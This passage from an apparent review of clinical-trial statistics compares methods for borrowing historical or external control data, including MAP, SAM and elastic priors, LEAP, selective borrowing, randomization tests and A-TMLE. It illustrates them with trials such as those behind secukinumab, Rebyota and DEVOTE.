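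The MAP prior assumes that the new trial differs from the old ones only as much as they differ from each other. This assumption fails if the old trials all predate an improvement in supportive care. Who picks the old trials also matters, because their results are usually public when the sponsor plans the new one. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* gives the example of three trials with control response rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. Someone can usually find a defensible reason to exclude the third, such as its age or a slightly different endpoint. Excluding it makes the remaining trials look more consistent, which encourages borrowing. It also lowers the average control response rate from 20% to 17.5%, which makes the new drug look better.

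### Six placebo patients and eight old trials

The secukinumab trial is a real example of how small a control arm can be with a MAP prior. *Anti-interleukin-17A monoclonal antibody secukinumab in treatment of ankylosing spondylitis* (Baeten, Baraliakos and colleagues, 2013) tested the antibody in 30 patients with an inflammatory disease of the spine, with 24 randomized to secukinumab and only 6 to placebo. The main outcome was the share of patients who had improved by at least 20% on a standard set of criteria at week 6.

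Eight earlier trials supplied 533 placebo patients. After allowing for differences between those trials, the investigators summarized them as a Beta(11, 32) distribution, equivalent to 11 responders and 32 non-responders. This gives an effective sample size of 43, so about twelve historical patients counted as one new patient. One of the six new placebo patients responded, which makes 12 responders out of 49, or 24.5%. On secukinumab, 14 of 23 patients responded (the analysis excluded one patient because of a dosing error), and the estimated response rate with a nearly vague prior was 59.2%. The posterior probability that secukinumab was better was 99.8%, above the 95% the investigators had required.

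The trial data alone could not have shown this. A Fisher exact test comparing 14 of 23 with 1 of 6 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.07. The prior was reasonable, and the observed placebo response was compatible with it, but six patients could hardly have contradicted it. If all six had responded, the placebo estimate would have been 17 out of 49, or 35%, and the probability that secukinumab was better would still have been about 98%, enough for the trial to be declared a success.

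This may be acceptable for a small early trial meant to decide whether a drug deserves further study, because a false positive would lead to a larger trial rather than a prescription. A later phase 3 trial of secukinumab assigned 122 patients to placebo.

### Adding a vague component

The robust MAP prior, which Schmidli and colleagues introduced in 2014, is meant to prevent that kind of stubbornness. It mixes the MAP prior with a vague one:

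p(θ) = w × p_MAP(θ) + (1 − w) × p_vague(θ).

The weight w is the prior probability that the historical and randomized controls are compatible. After the trial, Bayes' theorem updates it to

w* = w·f₁ / (w·f₁ + (1 − w)·f₀),

where f₁ and f₀ measure how well the MAP prior and the vague prior predicted the average outcome of the randomized controls. If the randomized controls land far from the historical average, f₁ collapses and the vague prior takes over.

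Statisticians disagree about whether this counts as dynamic borrowing. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* treats it as such, because the historical data have less influence when they conflict with the trial. Zhu and colleagues argue that it is not truly adaptive, because once the analyst fixes w, the prior contains a set amount of information and Bayes' theorem incorporates all of it. They attribute the mixture's protection against gross conflict to its heavy tails. Some of Zhu's co-authors developed a rival prior whose weight depends on the trial's data.

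Suppose the example trial uses w = 0.5, an informative component that counts all 300 external controls, and a vague component worth one patient. If the two control groups have the same observed mean, w* rises to 90%. If they differ by 4 points, it falls to 2%. The influence of the external data therefore depends on agreement, and it seems fair to call that dynamic. But if they differ by 2 points, w* still rises, to 66%, even though a real difference of that size would make the external controls seriously misleading.

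This happens because the vague component spreads its probability so widely that it predicted the randomized controls even worse. Widening it further adds to the problem. If its standard deviation is 100 points instead of 10, w* after a 2-point gap is 95%. The width of the vague component can therefore matter more than w, and a wider one is less cautious.

### Letting the trial set the discount

With both the elastic prior and the self-adapting mixture (SAM) prior, the amount of borrowing depends on the data from the randomized controls. The elastic prior starts with the fully informative prior and divides its variance by g(T), where T measures how much the external and randomized controls disagree. The function g takes values between 0 and 1 and falls as disagreement grows. In the example trial, the analyst might choose g so that it is nearly 1 when the two means agree and 0.1 when they differ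 by 2 points. The external controls would then count as almost 300 patients in the first case and 30 in the second.

For many common outcome distributions, this is a power prior with an a₀ that depends on the trial's results. According to Zhu and colleagues, its advantage is that in large enough samples it borrows fully from compatible controls and not at all from incompatible ones. It needs only enough patients to do this, whereas the commensurate prior often needs many studies. The function g is hard to choose. Analysts calibrate it by simulation, weighing false positives against power, and two analysts who choose different functions can get different answers from the same data.

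The SAM prior keeps the mixture form but calculates w from the trial. He, Thall and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Combining Randomized and External Control Data Using a Mixture Prior*, extend it to survival times in a design that can stop early, and describe how it works. The analyst first chooses δ, the smallest difference between the control groups that would make borrowing inappropriate. Doctors planning the trial can supply this number. The weight then depends on a likelihood ratio,

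R = L(θ = external mean) / max[L(θ = external mean + δ), L(θ = external mean − δ)],

which compares how well the randomized controls fit "no difference" with how well they fit a difference of δ in either direction. The weight is R/(1 + R).

With δ = 2 in the example trial, the SAM weight is 88% when the control groups agree, 50% when they differ by 1 point and 12% when they differ by 2. Bayes' theorem then updates it in the same way as a fixed weight:

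| Observed gap between control groups | Final weight on external controls, fixed w = 0.5 | Final weight, SAM with δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 90% | 98% |
| 1 point | 86% | 86% |
| 2 points | 66% | 21% |
| 3 points | 24% | 1% |

The SAM prior clearly performs better at a gap of 2 points, where the fixed mixture did poorly. But the first column shows the observed gap, not the true drift. In a trial with 100 randomized controls, the observed gap can be small by chance even when the drift is large, and the SAM prior then borrows more than the fixed mixture would.

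*Bayesian Prognostic Covariate Adjustment With Additive Mixture Priors* (2023), a paper from Unlearn, raises a more basic objection. A prior should describe what the analyst knew before the trial, but methods like SAM use the trial's data twice, first to set the weight and then to update it. The paper argues that this misuses Bayes' theorem. The elastic prior is open to the same criticism. The practical risk is overconfidence, because the final interval is calculated as if the discount had been fixed beforehand.

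That doesn't necessarily rule these methods out. Whatever they are called, an analyst can simulate their false positive rate and judge them by it, and the FDA's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian methods discusses elastic priors alongside power, commensurate and mixture priors. It is harder to establish whether any of them can raise power without also raising false positives under some amount of drift.

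### Rebyota

Borrowing also contributed to the approval of Rebyota, a suspension of gut microbes from donated stool that doctors give as an enema to prevent *Clostridioides difficile* infection from coming back. Its developer, Rebiotix, planned two placebo-controlled phase 3 trials. Khanna, Assi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Efficacy and Safety of RBX2660 in PUNCH CD3* that recruitment was difficult because patients could get unapproved stool transplants without risking a placebo. The FDA suggested designs such as formal Bayesian borrowing. Rebiotix ran one phase 3 trial, randomized 289 patients 2:1, and added data from its earlier phase 2 trial to the main analysis.

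The analysis used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which treats results from different trials as draws from a common distribution, much as the MAP prior does. The model borrowed information between the two trials about both the placebo success rate and the treatment effect. Success meant no recurrence of diarrhoea from the infection within eight weeks.

| | Placebo | Rebyota | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
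| Phase 2, observed | 19 of 43 (44.2%) | 25 of 39 (64.1%) | 19.9 points |
| Phase 3, observed | 53 of 85 (62.4%) | 126 of 177 (71.2%) | 8.8 points |
| Phase 3, after borrowing | 57.5% | 70.6% | 13.1 points |

Without borrowing, the phase 3 trial would have missed the usual 2.5% standard, because a simple comparison of the proportions gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.075. With borrowing, the posterior probability that Rebyota was better than placebo was 99.1%. Rebiotix had agreed two thresholds with the FDA, one of about 97.5%, which corresponded to one positive trial, and one of about 99.9%, which would have substituted for two. In its briefing document, the FDA (2022) concluded that the result met the lower threshold but not the higher one. The agency approved Rebyota on 30 November 2022, according to the American College of Physicians' *FDA approves first fecal microbiota product* (2022).

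The table shows that borrowing increased the estimated benefit mainly by lowering the placebo success rate. That rate fell by 4.9 points because placebo patients had done much worse in phase 2, while the rate for Rebyota barely changed. The two placebo groups differed by 18 points, which is borderline significant (two-sided p of about 0.05). Evidently, the model still borrowed some placebo data despite this difference. In the supplement, *RBX2660 for the Prevention of Recurrent Clostridioides difficile Infection* (2022), Khanna and colleagues explain that they chose the priors so that borrowing would shrink the more the trials disagreed. At the first interim analysis, the effective sample size borrowed could range from 0 to 86 patients, the full size of the phase 2 groups.

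The analysis has a good defence, though, because the phase 2 trial was itself randomized. Its low placebo rate could be compared with the rate in a Rebyota group from the same population. The model could therefore combine two randomized comparisons, as an ordinary meta-analysis does, which is much safer than borrowing a control group alone. For the same reason, Rebyota is a weaker precedent for hybrid trials that borrow only controls.

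The lower threshold held false positives to 2.5% only if no borrowing took place. During its review, the FDA also asked Rebiotix to apply the phase 3 rules about which patients to count to the phase 2 data. This raised the posterior probability from 98.6% to 99.1%. The conclusion stayed the same, but the change could have altered it if the result had been closer to the threshold.

### A prior on the digital twin's bias

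Bayesian PROCOVA applies the same idea to digital twins. Ordinary PROCOVA uses the randomized controls to estimate how far the twins' predictions are off on average, with no prior assumption about the size of that error. The Bayesian version adds a prior based on how the predictions compared with real outcomes among historical controls. If the predictions were accurate for those patients, the analyst expects only a small bias in the new trial.

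*Bayesian prognostic covariate adjustment* (2020), an early version of the method, reports that a very wide setting of this prior reproduces ordinary PROCOVA, while a very narrow one makes the analysis behave like a single-arm trial. In the example trial with an R² of 0.25, the standard error is 1.06 with the very wide prior and 0.61 with the very narrow one, where the twins replace the control arm entirely.

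Under an intermediate prior, the bias is typically around 0.87 points in either direction. This prior carries as much information about the bias as the 100 randomized controls do, so the estimated bias is halfway between zero and the value estimated from those controls alone. If the twins are accurate, power rises from 81% to 96%. If their predictions are 2 points too low, the analysis removes only half of the error, whereas ordinary PROCOVA would remove all of it. The estimated effect is then 1 point too high with the intermediate prior, and the false positive rate is about 18%.

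The 2023 version protects against this by mixing an informative prior with a weakly informative one. When the historical data conflict with the trial, the results should resemble those of ordinary PROCOVA. In the Unlearn researchers' simulations, the 2023 version controlled bias and had lower variance than ordinary PROCOVA. The researchers also give the mixture weight its own prior, so sponsors can specify everything before the trial begins and no data are used twice.

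If the weight's prior is independent of the other unknowns, averaging over the weight gives exactly the same prior for the drug's effect as fixing the weight at its average value. For example, a weight that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 gives the same prior as a fixed weight of 0.5. Bayesian PROCOVA is therefore a fixed mixture and has the same strengths and weaknesses, including a tendency to keep borrowing when the bias is moderate.

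### Discounting patients one at a time

All of these priors discount the external data as a block. Alt, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LEAP*, call this "blanket discounting" and object that perhaps only some external patients are unsuitable. Matching on baseline characteristics can't identify them all, because it leaves outcome drift in place. Their latent exchangeability prior (LEAP) assumes that the external controls are a mixture of K hidden groups, one of which has the same outcome distribution as the trial's controls:

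f(y) = γ₁ f(y | θ₁) + γ₂ f(y | θ₂) + … + γ_K f(y | θ_K).

Here θ₁ describes the trial's controls, and γ₁ is the share of external patients who belong with them. The computation repeatedly assigns each external patient to a group, pools those in the first group with the randomized controls, and averages the results over many assignments. A patient's chance of joining the first group is

γ₁ f(y | θ₁) / [γ₁ f(y | θ₁) + … + γ_K f(y | θ_K)],

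so patients whose outcomes look typical of the trial's controls count for more. The number assigned to the first group is the "sample size contribution", LEAP's version of the effective sample size. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) shows that, for any one assignment, the result is again a weighted average of the randomized mean and the external mean, with the weight set by that number.

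Alt and colleagues designed LEAP with two trials of apremilast, a psoriasis drug, in mind. The first trial had 282 placebo patients, and the second, with a similar design, had only 137. To stop the larger group from dominating, they cap γ₁ at the ratio of current to historical patients. In the example trial the cap would be 100/300, so LEAP would borrow about 100 external patients at most. One limitation is that they designed LEAP for a single external dataset. The software package *hdbayes* (2025) handles several by stacking them into one, but this discards the information a MAP prior uses about how studies differ.

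LEAP works best when the external data contain a distinct group of patients who differ from the trial's controls. If half the external controls averaged 20 points and the rest averaged 50 like the trial's controls, a cut-off of 35 would classify about 93% of them correctly. A slight drift that affects everyone is much harder to detect. Suppose half the external controls come from a population averaging 50 and half from one averaging 48. A patient who scores 60 has a 55% chance of belonging to the first, and a patient who scores 36 has a 44% chance. Individual scores vary so much that they barely distinguish the two populations, even when the analyst knows both averages exactly. In a real trial, analysts must also estimate the averages, and Zhu and colleagues warn that patient-level methods have little power to judge exchangeability when randomized controls are scarce.

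## The case for testing, selecting or correcting external controls

Bayesian methods use a single discount to account for everything that might be wrong with the external controls. That discount is poorly suited to both covariate shift, which reweighting can remove, and drift, which remains after reweighting. Many statisticians who work on causal inference prefer to state the assumptions that make borrowing valid and check them against the randomized controls. Zhu and colleagues argue in their review that many apparent differences between Bayesian and other borrowing methods result from different assumptions about exchangeability.

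In this approach, the analyst first adjusts for covariate shift and then handles drift by testing for it, dropping external controls that show it, or estimating and subtracting it. The trial-only estimate remains available as a benchmark. The tutorial *Robust Estimation and Inference with Selective Borrowing in Hybrid Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that this benchmark should already adjust for baseline covariates, as should the benchmark in a fair test of PROCOVA.

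### Adjusting for covariate shift

The usual tool is the sampling propensity score, π(X), the probability that a person with characteristics X comes from the trial rather than the external source. The analyst estimates it from the combined data and gives each external control the weight π(X)/(1 − π(X)). In the earlier example, half the trial's patients but 70% of the external controls have severe disease. With 300 people in the trial and 300 external controls, the weight is 150/210 = 0.71 for an external patient with severe disease and 150/90 = 1.67 for one with mild disease, so the severe and mild external patients each count as 150 people, as in the trial. Unequal weights reduce precision somewhat, and these 300 external patients provide about as much information as 252 equally weighted ones.

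Matching is a cruder alternative that keeps only external patients whose scores resemble those of trial patients. Zhu, Huang and colleagues start their worked example with about 11,700 registry patients and keep one for each of 335 trial patients, partly to stop the registry from dominating the analysis. They also exclude anyone whose age or tumour size falls outside the trial's range. The registry doesn't have to cover that whole range. If it has no patients with tumours smaller than 3 cm, the trial's own controls can still represent them.

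A third option is to model the outcome. The analyst uses all the controls to predict outcomes from baseline data, then averages the predictions over the trial's patients. This works if the outcome model is right, just as weighting works if the propensity model is right. Doubly robust estimators combine the two:

control mean = (average prediction over trial patients) + (weighted average prediction error over all controls).

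The estimate converges on the right answer if either the prediction model or the weighting model is correct, provided there is no drift. If the predictions are correct, their errors average zero whatever weights are used, and if the weights are correct, the second term corrects bad predictions.

That proviso is easy to overlook because the formula resembles PROCOVA's, in which a biased prediction cancels out. PROCOVA averages the errors of the randomized controls only, whereas this formula also includes the errors of the external controls. Drift therefore enters the estimate just as it does in plain pooling, however well both models fit.

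### Pooling only if the control groups agree

Test-then-pool is the simplest response to drift. The analyst tests whether randomized and external controls with the same characteristics have the same average outcome. If the test finds no significant difference, the analyst pools the two groups. Otherwise, the analyst uses only the randomized controls.

The method needs a test that can detect any drift large enough to matter, which is rarely possible with a small control arm. In the example trial, a conventional 5% test would miss a 2-point drift more than half the time. Zhu and colleagues list two further problems in their review. A rejection discards every external patient, even if most were suitable. The decision to pool also depends on chance, so a final confidence interval that ignores this step can be too narrow.

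Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof, allowing pooling only when the data show that drift is smaller than some margin. This is more logical than testing for a difference, because failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. But it can be extremely strict. With a 2-point margin and a 5% error rate, the control groups in the example trial would have to agree to within 0.1 points, which would happen only about 7% of the time even with no drift.

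Other two-step methods make the choice between pooled and trial-only estimates less all-or-nothing. One of them, ES-CVTMLE, divides the data into several parts. For each part, it uses the remaining data to choose the estimate likely to have the smaller average squared error, then calculates that estimate on the held-out part. The final result averages these estimates, so external data can contribute to some parts and not others.

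The CALGB 9633 trial shows how much a passed test can change an analysis. It randomized 344 patients with stage IB non-small-cell lung cancer to chemotherapy or observation after surgery, but it recruited slowly and was too small to show who benefited. In 2023 Shu Yang and co-authors combined 319 of its patients with 15,166 from the National Cancer Database, a large American registry, to study whether the effect of chemotherapy depended on tumour size. Their "elastic" method first tests whether the registry is compatible with the trial, and they borrowed the registry data because the test found no significant conflict.

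Yang and colleagues report that, for a tumour of 4.82 cm, chemotherapy lowered three-year mortality by 9.4 percentage points in the trial alone, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20.2-point reduction to a 1.5-point increase. Adding the registry data changed the estimated reduction to 7.6 points, with an interval from 3.7 to 11.5. The trial would have needed nearly eight times as many patients to narrow the interval that much without the registry.

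The compatibility test offers limited reassurance about such a large gain. The trial's own estimate is uncertain by about 11 points in either direction, so the registry could be wrong by several points without conflicting with it. There is also reason to suspect drift because the registry, unlike the trial, did not record ECOG performance status, a standard rating of how well patients can look after themselves and carry on with daily life. Doctors probably consider performance status when deciding who can tolerate chemotherapy.

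Yang and colleagues classify the finding as exploratory because the question about tumour size was not prespecified. They would consider even a prespecified analysis supportive evidence at best. That analysis would still assume that registry patients are exchangeable with the trial's arms, which is only partly testable, and that the effect of chemotherapy follows the chosen function of tumour size. The estimated trend towards more benefit with larger tumours was also compatible with no trend.

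### Keeping the compatible patients

Selective borrowing avoids the all-or-nothing decision by looking for external patients who fit the trial. Chenyin Gao and colleagues published one version in 2025, which uses the adaptive lasso, a regression technique that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. Zhu, Huang and colleagues set out the steps:

1. Fit one outcome model to the randomized controls and another to the external controls.
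2. For each external patient i, subtract the first model's prediction from the second's. The difference, b̂ᵢ, is that patient's estimated bias.
3. Replace the estimates b̂ with refined values b that minimize (b̂ − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b̂ − b) + λ Σᵢ |bᵢ|/|b̂ᵢ|^ν.
4. Keep the external patients whose refined bias is zero and analyse them with a doubly robust estimator.

In the third step, the first term penalizes moving away from the estimates, and Σ measures their uncertainty. The second term penalizes any nonzero bias, and it weighs most heavily on biases with small estimates because it divides by |b̂ᵢ|. The tuning parameters λ and ν set the strength of this penalty. For a single patient whose estimated bias has a variance of 1, with λ = 2 and ν = 1, the rule sets any estimate below 1 point to zero and keeps the patient. It shrinks an estimate of 2 points only to 1.5, so it drops the patient.

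The method works in large samples if some external patients are free of drift and the analysis can identify them. It helps most when drift is confined to a recognizable type of patient, such as people over 80. Two patients with the same baseline characteristics get the same estimated bias, however different their outcomes were. The example trial has no remaining covariates to separate patients, so the method would keep or drop all 300 external controls together, as test-then-pool does. *Doubly Protected Estimation for Survival Outcomes Utilizing External Controls* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to survival times and applies it to galcanezumab, a drug that prevents migraine.

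Zhu, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Statistical Validity and Power in Hybrid Controlled Trials*, designed a version for small trials. It judges each external patient by his or her actual outcome, using a technique called conformal inference. In its simplest form, the analyst divides the randomized controls into a training set and a calibration set, for example in a ratio of 3:1. A model fitted to the training set then predicts outcomes for the calibration patients and the external patients. The p-value for an external patient is

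p = (number of calibration patients with an error at least as large + 1) / (number of calibration patients + 1).

In the example trial, 75 randomized controls would train the model and 25 would calibrate it. Suppose the model predicts 50 for an external patient who scored 35, an error of 15 points. If 3 of the 25 calibration patients have errors at least that large, the p-value is 4/26 = 0.15. The analyst keeps patients whose p-values exceed a threshold γ. If an external patient is exchangeable with the randomized controls, the chance of wrongly excluding that patient is at most γ, regardless of the sample size or how poorly the model predicts. This guarantee requires a stronger form of exchangeability than the doubly robust estimators do, because it applies to the whole distribution of outcomes and not just the average.

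Splitting the control arm wastes data, so Zhu, Yang and Wang also describe a cross-validated version that uses every randomized control for both training and calibration. This version has a weaker guarantee, which bounds the chance of wrongly excluding an external control by roughly 2γ plus a small term.

The threshold γ ranges from 0, which keeps every external control, to 1, which keeps none. Zhu, Yang and Wang choose the value that minimizes the estimated mean squared error of the treatment effect, which is its squared bias plus its variance. They estimate the bias at each threshold by comparing the resulting estimate with the trial-only estimate, which is unbiased but noisy. They considered setting γ to limit wrongful exclusions, as in ordinary multiple testing, but they worry more that tests with little power will keep many patients who would bias the estimate.

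Selecting external patients by their outcomes also pulls their average towards the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. Suppose the analyst of the example trial sets γ at 0.6, which keeps external patients who scored within about 5 points of the prediction. With 2 points of drift, 39% of the external patients qualify, and their average is only 0.2 points below the prediction, so most of the drift seems to have gone. If there is no drift but the randomized controls happened to score 1 point too high, the selected external patients will average about 0.9 points too high as well. They repeat the chance error that borrowing was supposed to average out, so a standard error that treats them as independent evidence will be too small.

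### Reshuffling treatment labels within the trial

Zhu, Yang and Wang therefore pair selection with a randomization test, an idea that goes back to Fisher. It tests the "sharp" null hypothesis that the treatment made no difference to any patient in the trial. Under that hypothesis, every patient would have had the same outcome in either arm, so the analyst can work out what the trial would have found with a different random assignment:

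1. Estimate the treatment effect with whatever borrowing method the plan specifies.
2. Reassign the trial's patients to treatment and control at random, by the same procedure the trial used. External patients remain controls.
3. Repeat the entire analysis with the new labels, including the selection of external patients.
4. Do this many times, perhaps 1,000. The p-value is the share of estimates at least as large as the real one, counting the real one among them.

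The external patients' labels must stay fixed because those patients were not randomized. If the analyst reshuffled these labels too, the comparison would include differences between the data sources that did not come from random assignment.

Zhu, Yang and Wang prove that a 5% test of this kind gives false positives at most 5% of the time. The guarantee holds for any trial size, amount of drift and borrowing method, even if every model is wrong. In the example trial, drift gave plain pooling a false positive rate of 41%. The test brings the rate back to 2.5% because the reshuffled estimates contain the same bias as the real one, which therefore no longer stands out. Unlike the usual test, this one checks whether the treatment affected any patients, not whether it had an average effect, so a result could be significant even if the average effect were zero.

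The guarantee says nothing about power, and the example trial shows why power is hard to gain. With plain pooling, every reshuffled estimate equals

0.75 × (mean of all 300 trial patients − external mean) + 0.5 × (difference between the trial's two arms).

Reshuffling leaves the first term unchanged, so the estimates rank in the same order as the trial-only differences, and a one-sided test gives the same p-value with or without the external controls. Power stays at 69%, compared with 93% for ordinary pooling when there is no drift.

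Pooling does matter for the two-sided test that Zhu, Yang and Wang use, which compares the absolute sizes of the estimates. If the drug works and there is no drift, the first term is usually positive, so nearly all the large reshuffled estimates favour the drug. A two-sided 5% test then behaves like a one-sided 5% test, with 79% power. If the external controls did 2 points better than they should, the first term would often be negative, and power would drop to just over 50%. In their simulations, full borrowing likewise raised the power of the randomization test when the external controls were unbiased and lowered it substantially when they had a hidden bias.

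Selective borrowing breaks the link with the trial-only ranking because the selected patients change from one reshuffle to the next. According to Zhu, Yang and Wang, their adaptive threshold gives more power than the trial alone when the bias is negligible or large enough to detect, but it can give less when the bias matters and is hard to detect. A sponsor cannot know beforehand which case will apply. Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to a lung cancer trial with external controls from the National Cancer Database.

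The tutorial by Zhu, Huang and colleagues works through the same kind of problem with artificial data that imitate CALGB 9633 and the registry. Three-year survival was 80% among 167 treated patients, 74% among 168 randomized controls and 68% among 335 matched external controls. The table gives the estimated improvement in survival.

| Analysis | External patients used | Improvement (points) | Standard error | Ordinary p-value | Randomization p-value |
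|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| All matched controls | 335 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 0.009 | 0.12 |
| Conformal selection | 153 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Using all the matched controls nearly doubled the apparent benefit, which was highly significant under the ordinary test but not significant under the randomization test. Conformal selection brought the estimate back to the value from the trial alone.

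The tutorial attributes the lower randomization p-values to greater efficiency. With full borrowing, the drop could instead have occurred because the two-sided test effectively became one-sided. The external controls did worse than the randomized controls, so the reshuffled estimates leaned towards a benefit. The p-value fell from 0.23 with the trial data alone to 0.12, about the halving that such a change would produce. The same effect may explain part of the smaller drop with conformal selection.

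The adaptive lasso kept only one of the 335 external patients. Its estimate of 5.6 points was almost the same as the trial's, but its standard error was 4.3 points, compared with 4.6 for the trial-only analysis in the same software. One extra patient can't reduce the variance by 13%, so the difference must come from the estimators or from how their standard errors are calculated. A narrower interval is therefore not always a result of borrowing.

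### Subtracting the bias

If every external patient is biased, selection should leave nobody to borrow. A third group of methods keeps them all and estimates the bias. The best developed of these is adaptive targeted maximum likelihood estimation (A-TMLE), which van der Laan, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive-TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect*, applied to combinations of trial and real-world data. They write the effect as

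effect = pooled effect − bias.

When the external source contains only controls, the bias is the average over all patients of

(share of controls with the same characteristics who are external) × (average trial control outcome − average external control outcome, given those characteristics).

In the example trial, this is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points, which is how much pooling overstates the drug's effect. The bias can come from any source, including differences in how the two datasets measure the outcome.

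To estimate the bias, A-TMLE starts with a very large set of simple functions of the baseline data and uses a lasso to discard most of them, leaving a "working model". If this model is empty, the method pools the data. If it is complex enough to describe any possible pattern of bias, the method relies on the trial's outcomes alone. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore argue that precision depends on the complexity of the bias, not its size. External data should still improve precision when the bias is large but follows a simple pattern.

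This is an attractive idea, but it helps much less when the external patients are all controls. Suppose drift is the same for everyone in the example trial. The natural estimate is the gap between the randomized and external means, and subtracting three quarters of that gap from the pooled effect gives

treated mean − (0.25 × randomized mean + 0.75 × external mean) − 0.75 × (randomized mean − external mean) = treated mean − randomized mean.

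When the analysis estimates a constant shift between external and trial controls and subtracts it, the external mean cancels, leaving the ordinary trial-only estimate. Even with a bias this simple, the external controls then add no information about the mean outcome. With useful covariates, they can still help show how outcomes vary between patients, as in PROCOVA. Any further gain requires the analysis to set the shift to zero, and depends on the true shift being close to zero.

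When the external source also contains treated patients, the analyst can compare treated and untreated patients within it. If being outside the trial lowers everyone's outcome by 2 points on both treatments, the shift cancels in that comparison. The external data then act as a second, nonrandomized study of the treatment. In the main simulations by van der Laan and colleagues, the external data contained both groups. With simple patterns of bias, A-TMLE was about 1.1 times as efficient as the trial alone when the external dataset was the same size as the trial, and about twice as efficient when it was three times as large. Its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. More complicated patterns of bias reduced the efficiency gain.

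In the same simulations, ES-CVTMLE gained moderately when the bias was small but almost nothing when it was large, because it then rejected the external data in most parts of the sample. More generally, Zhu and colleagues explain in their review that when the bias is complex, the analysis uses most of the external information to learn the bias's shape, which leaves little for estimating the treatment effect. They consider it important that a method can gain nothing in such cases, because this protects the false positive rate.

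### Insulin degludec and insurance claims

Van der Laan and colleagues tested A-TMLE on DEVOTE, a trial that randomized 7,637 people with type 2 diabetes to insulin degludec or insulin glargine. The trial was designed to show that degludec did not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events by more than 30%. The researchers looked for evidence of a stronger conclusion, that degludec lowers the risk. Novo Nordisk, which makes degludec, funded their analysis.

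The external patients came from Optum's database of American insurance claims and were taking one insulin or the other. Van der Laan and colleagues applied the trial's eligibility criteria to them and started each patient's follow-up when that patient began the drug. Several differences from the trial remained. A committee had confirmed the events in the trial, whereas claims data may miss some. The trial ended in 2017, but the claims ran to 2021 to include enough people on degludec. Patients in a trial may also take their insulin more reliably than patients in routine care.

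The table shows the difference in the percentage of patients who died of cardiovascular causes or had a non-fatal heart attack or stroke. Negative numbers favour degludec, and brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Analysis | 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | −0.19 (−1.18 to 0.80) | −0.70 (−1.89 to 0.48) | −1.81 (−4.07 to 0.45) |
| Simple pooling | −0.91 (−1.57 to −0.25) | −1.03 (−1.83 to −0.23) | 0.40 (−0.71 to 1.50) |
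| ES-CVTMLE | −0.15 (−1.14 to 0.84) | −0.70 (−1.88 to 0.49) | −1.59 (−3.69 to 0.72) |
| A-TMLE | −0.59 (−1.12 to −0.05) | −0.65 (−1.29 to −0.001) | −1.80 (−3.86 to 0.25) |

At two years, pooling reversed the direction of the estimate, which suggests that the claims data were biased. A-TMLE brought the estimate back almost exactly to the trial's value, but its confidence interval was only 9% narrower than the trial's. At 1.5 years, the A-TMLE estimate was also close to the trial's, and its confidence interval was little more than half as wide and just excluded zero. Van der Laan and colleagues present the results at 1 and 1.5 years as support for degludec's superiority.

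At 1 year, the trial alone gave a difference of 0.19 points, pooling gave 0.91, and A-TMLE gave 0.59, so the corrected estimate was still more than halfway from the trial's result to the pooled one. The trial's estimate may have been too small by chance, since its interval easily includes 0.59, or the working model may have been too simple and left some bias. The data can't distinguish these explanations, and whether the result is significant depends on which is right.

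The gain is also surprisingly large. A-TMLE narrowed the trial's intervals at 1 and 1.5 years as much as enrolling about 3.4 times as many patients would, while the simulations with simple bias showed at most about a twofold gain. Either a larger external dataset or a working model that left out part of the bias could explain the difference.

The A-TMLE interval is trustworthy only if the working model comes close to the true bias. Because the claims data include both treated and untreated patients, that bias includes any that arises from how doctors chose between the two insulins. If they gave the newer one to patients who were healthier or wealthier in ways the claims don't record, the resulting shift in outcomes would differ between the two groups and would not cancel. The randomized arms can reveal this in principle, but with events this rare they can estimate it only imprecisely.

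Yang and colleagues classify the DEVOTE result as exploratory because the analysis came after the trial, superiority was not the trial's hypothesis, and nobody had specified the borrowing model beforehand. This follows from their proposed rule that, if researchers could feasibly and ethically test a treatment in a randomized trial, primary evidence needs both a randomized comparison and a key assumption that was fixed in advance and can be probed. DEVOTE and CALGB 9633 both had the randomized comparison but did not meet the second requirement.

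In their view, the same design could provide primary evidence if the borrowing rule were prespecified and limited the bias from external data. A-TMLE doesn't yet offer such a limit for trials of ordinary size. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest reducing the risk of leftover bias by using a larger working model than cross-validation selects, or by forcing important covariates into it. Either choice reduces precision somewhat, and they leave open how to balance bias against precision.

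## The case for replacing the control arm

Every method described so far keeps at least some randomized controls. Supporters of replacement point out that many trials have none, and that someone still has to choose a comparison for the treated patients. Bertolini, Fuller and colleagues (2026), who work at Unlearn, the company behind PROCOVA, make this case in detail in *Digital Twins as Synthetic Controls in Single-Arm Trials*.

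Single-arm trials don't provide the gold-standard evidence of randomized ones, but sponsors run them to decide early whether a drug is worth pursuing, to follow patients after a randomized trial or after approval, and sometimes to apply for accelerated approval. According to Bertolini and colleagues, most of these trials either build no formal control group from outside data or rely on propensity scores. A good prediction model could improve on both approaches.

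### Sparing patients a placebo

The ethical argument is most persuasive for fatal diseases that cause irreversible damage, such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses patients. If the drug turns out to work, someone who spent a year on placebo can't get back the abilities they lost in that year.

Patients may also refuse to join a trial with a control group. Van der Schaar, Peck and colleagues (2025) note in *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* that people who see little benefit in being in one may look for a trial that gives everyone the drug, or try treatments outside trials. Sometimes a proper placebo group is impossible, for example when the treatment is an operation or its side effects reveal who is receiving it.

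The argument that a control arm denies patients a useful drug is weaker when nobody knows whether the drug works, which is the usual reason for a trial. Unlearn reanalyzed one trial in ALS and one in Huntington's disease. Neither had found a benefit from its drug, so the placebo patients had missed nothing. A misleading single-arm trial could have led many more patients to take a useless drug for years.

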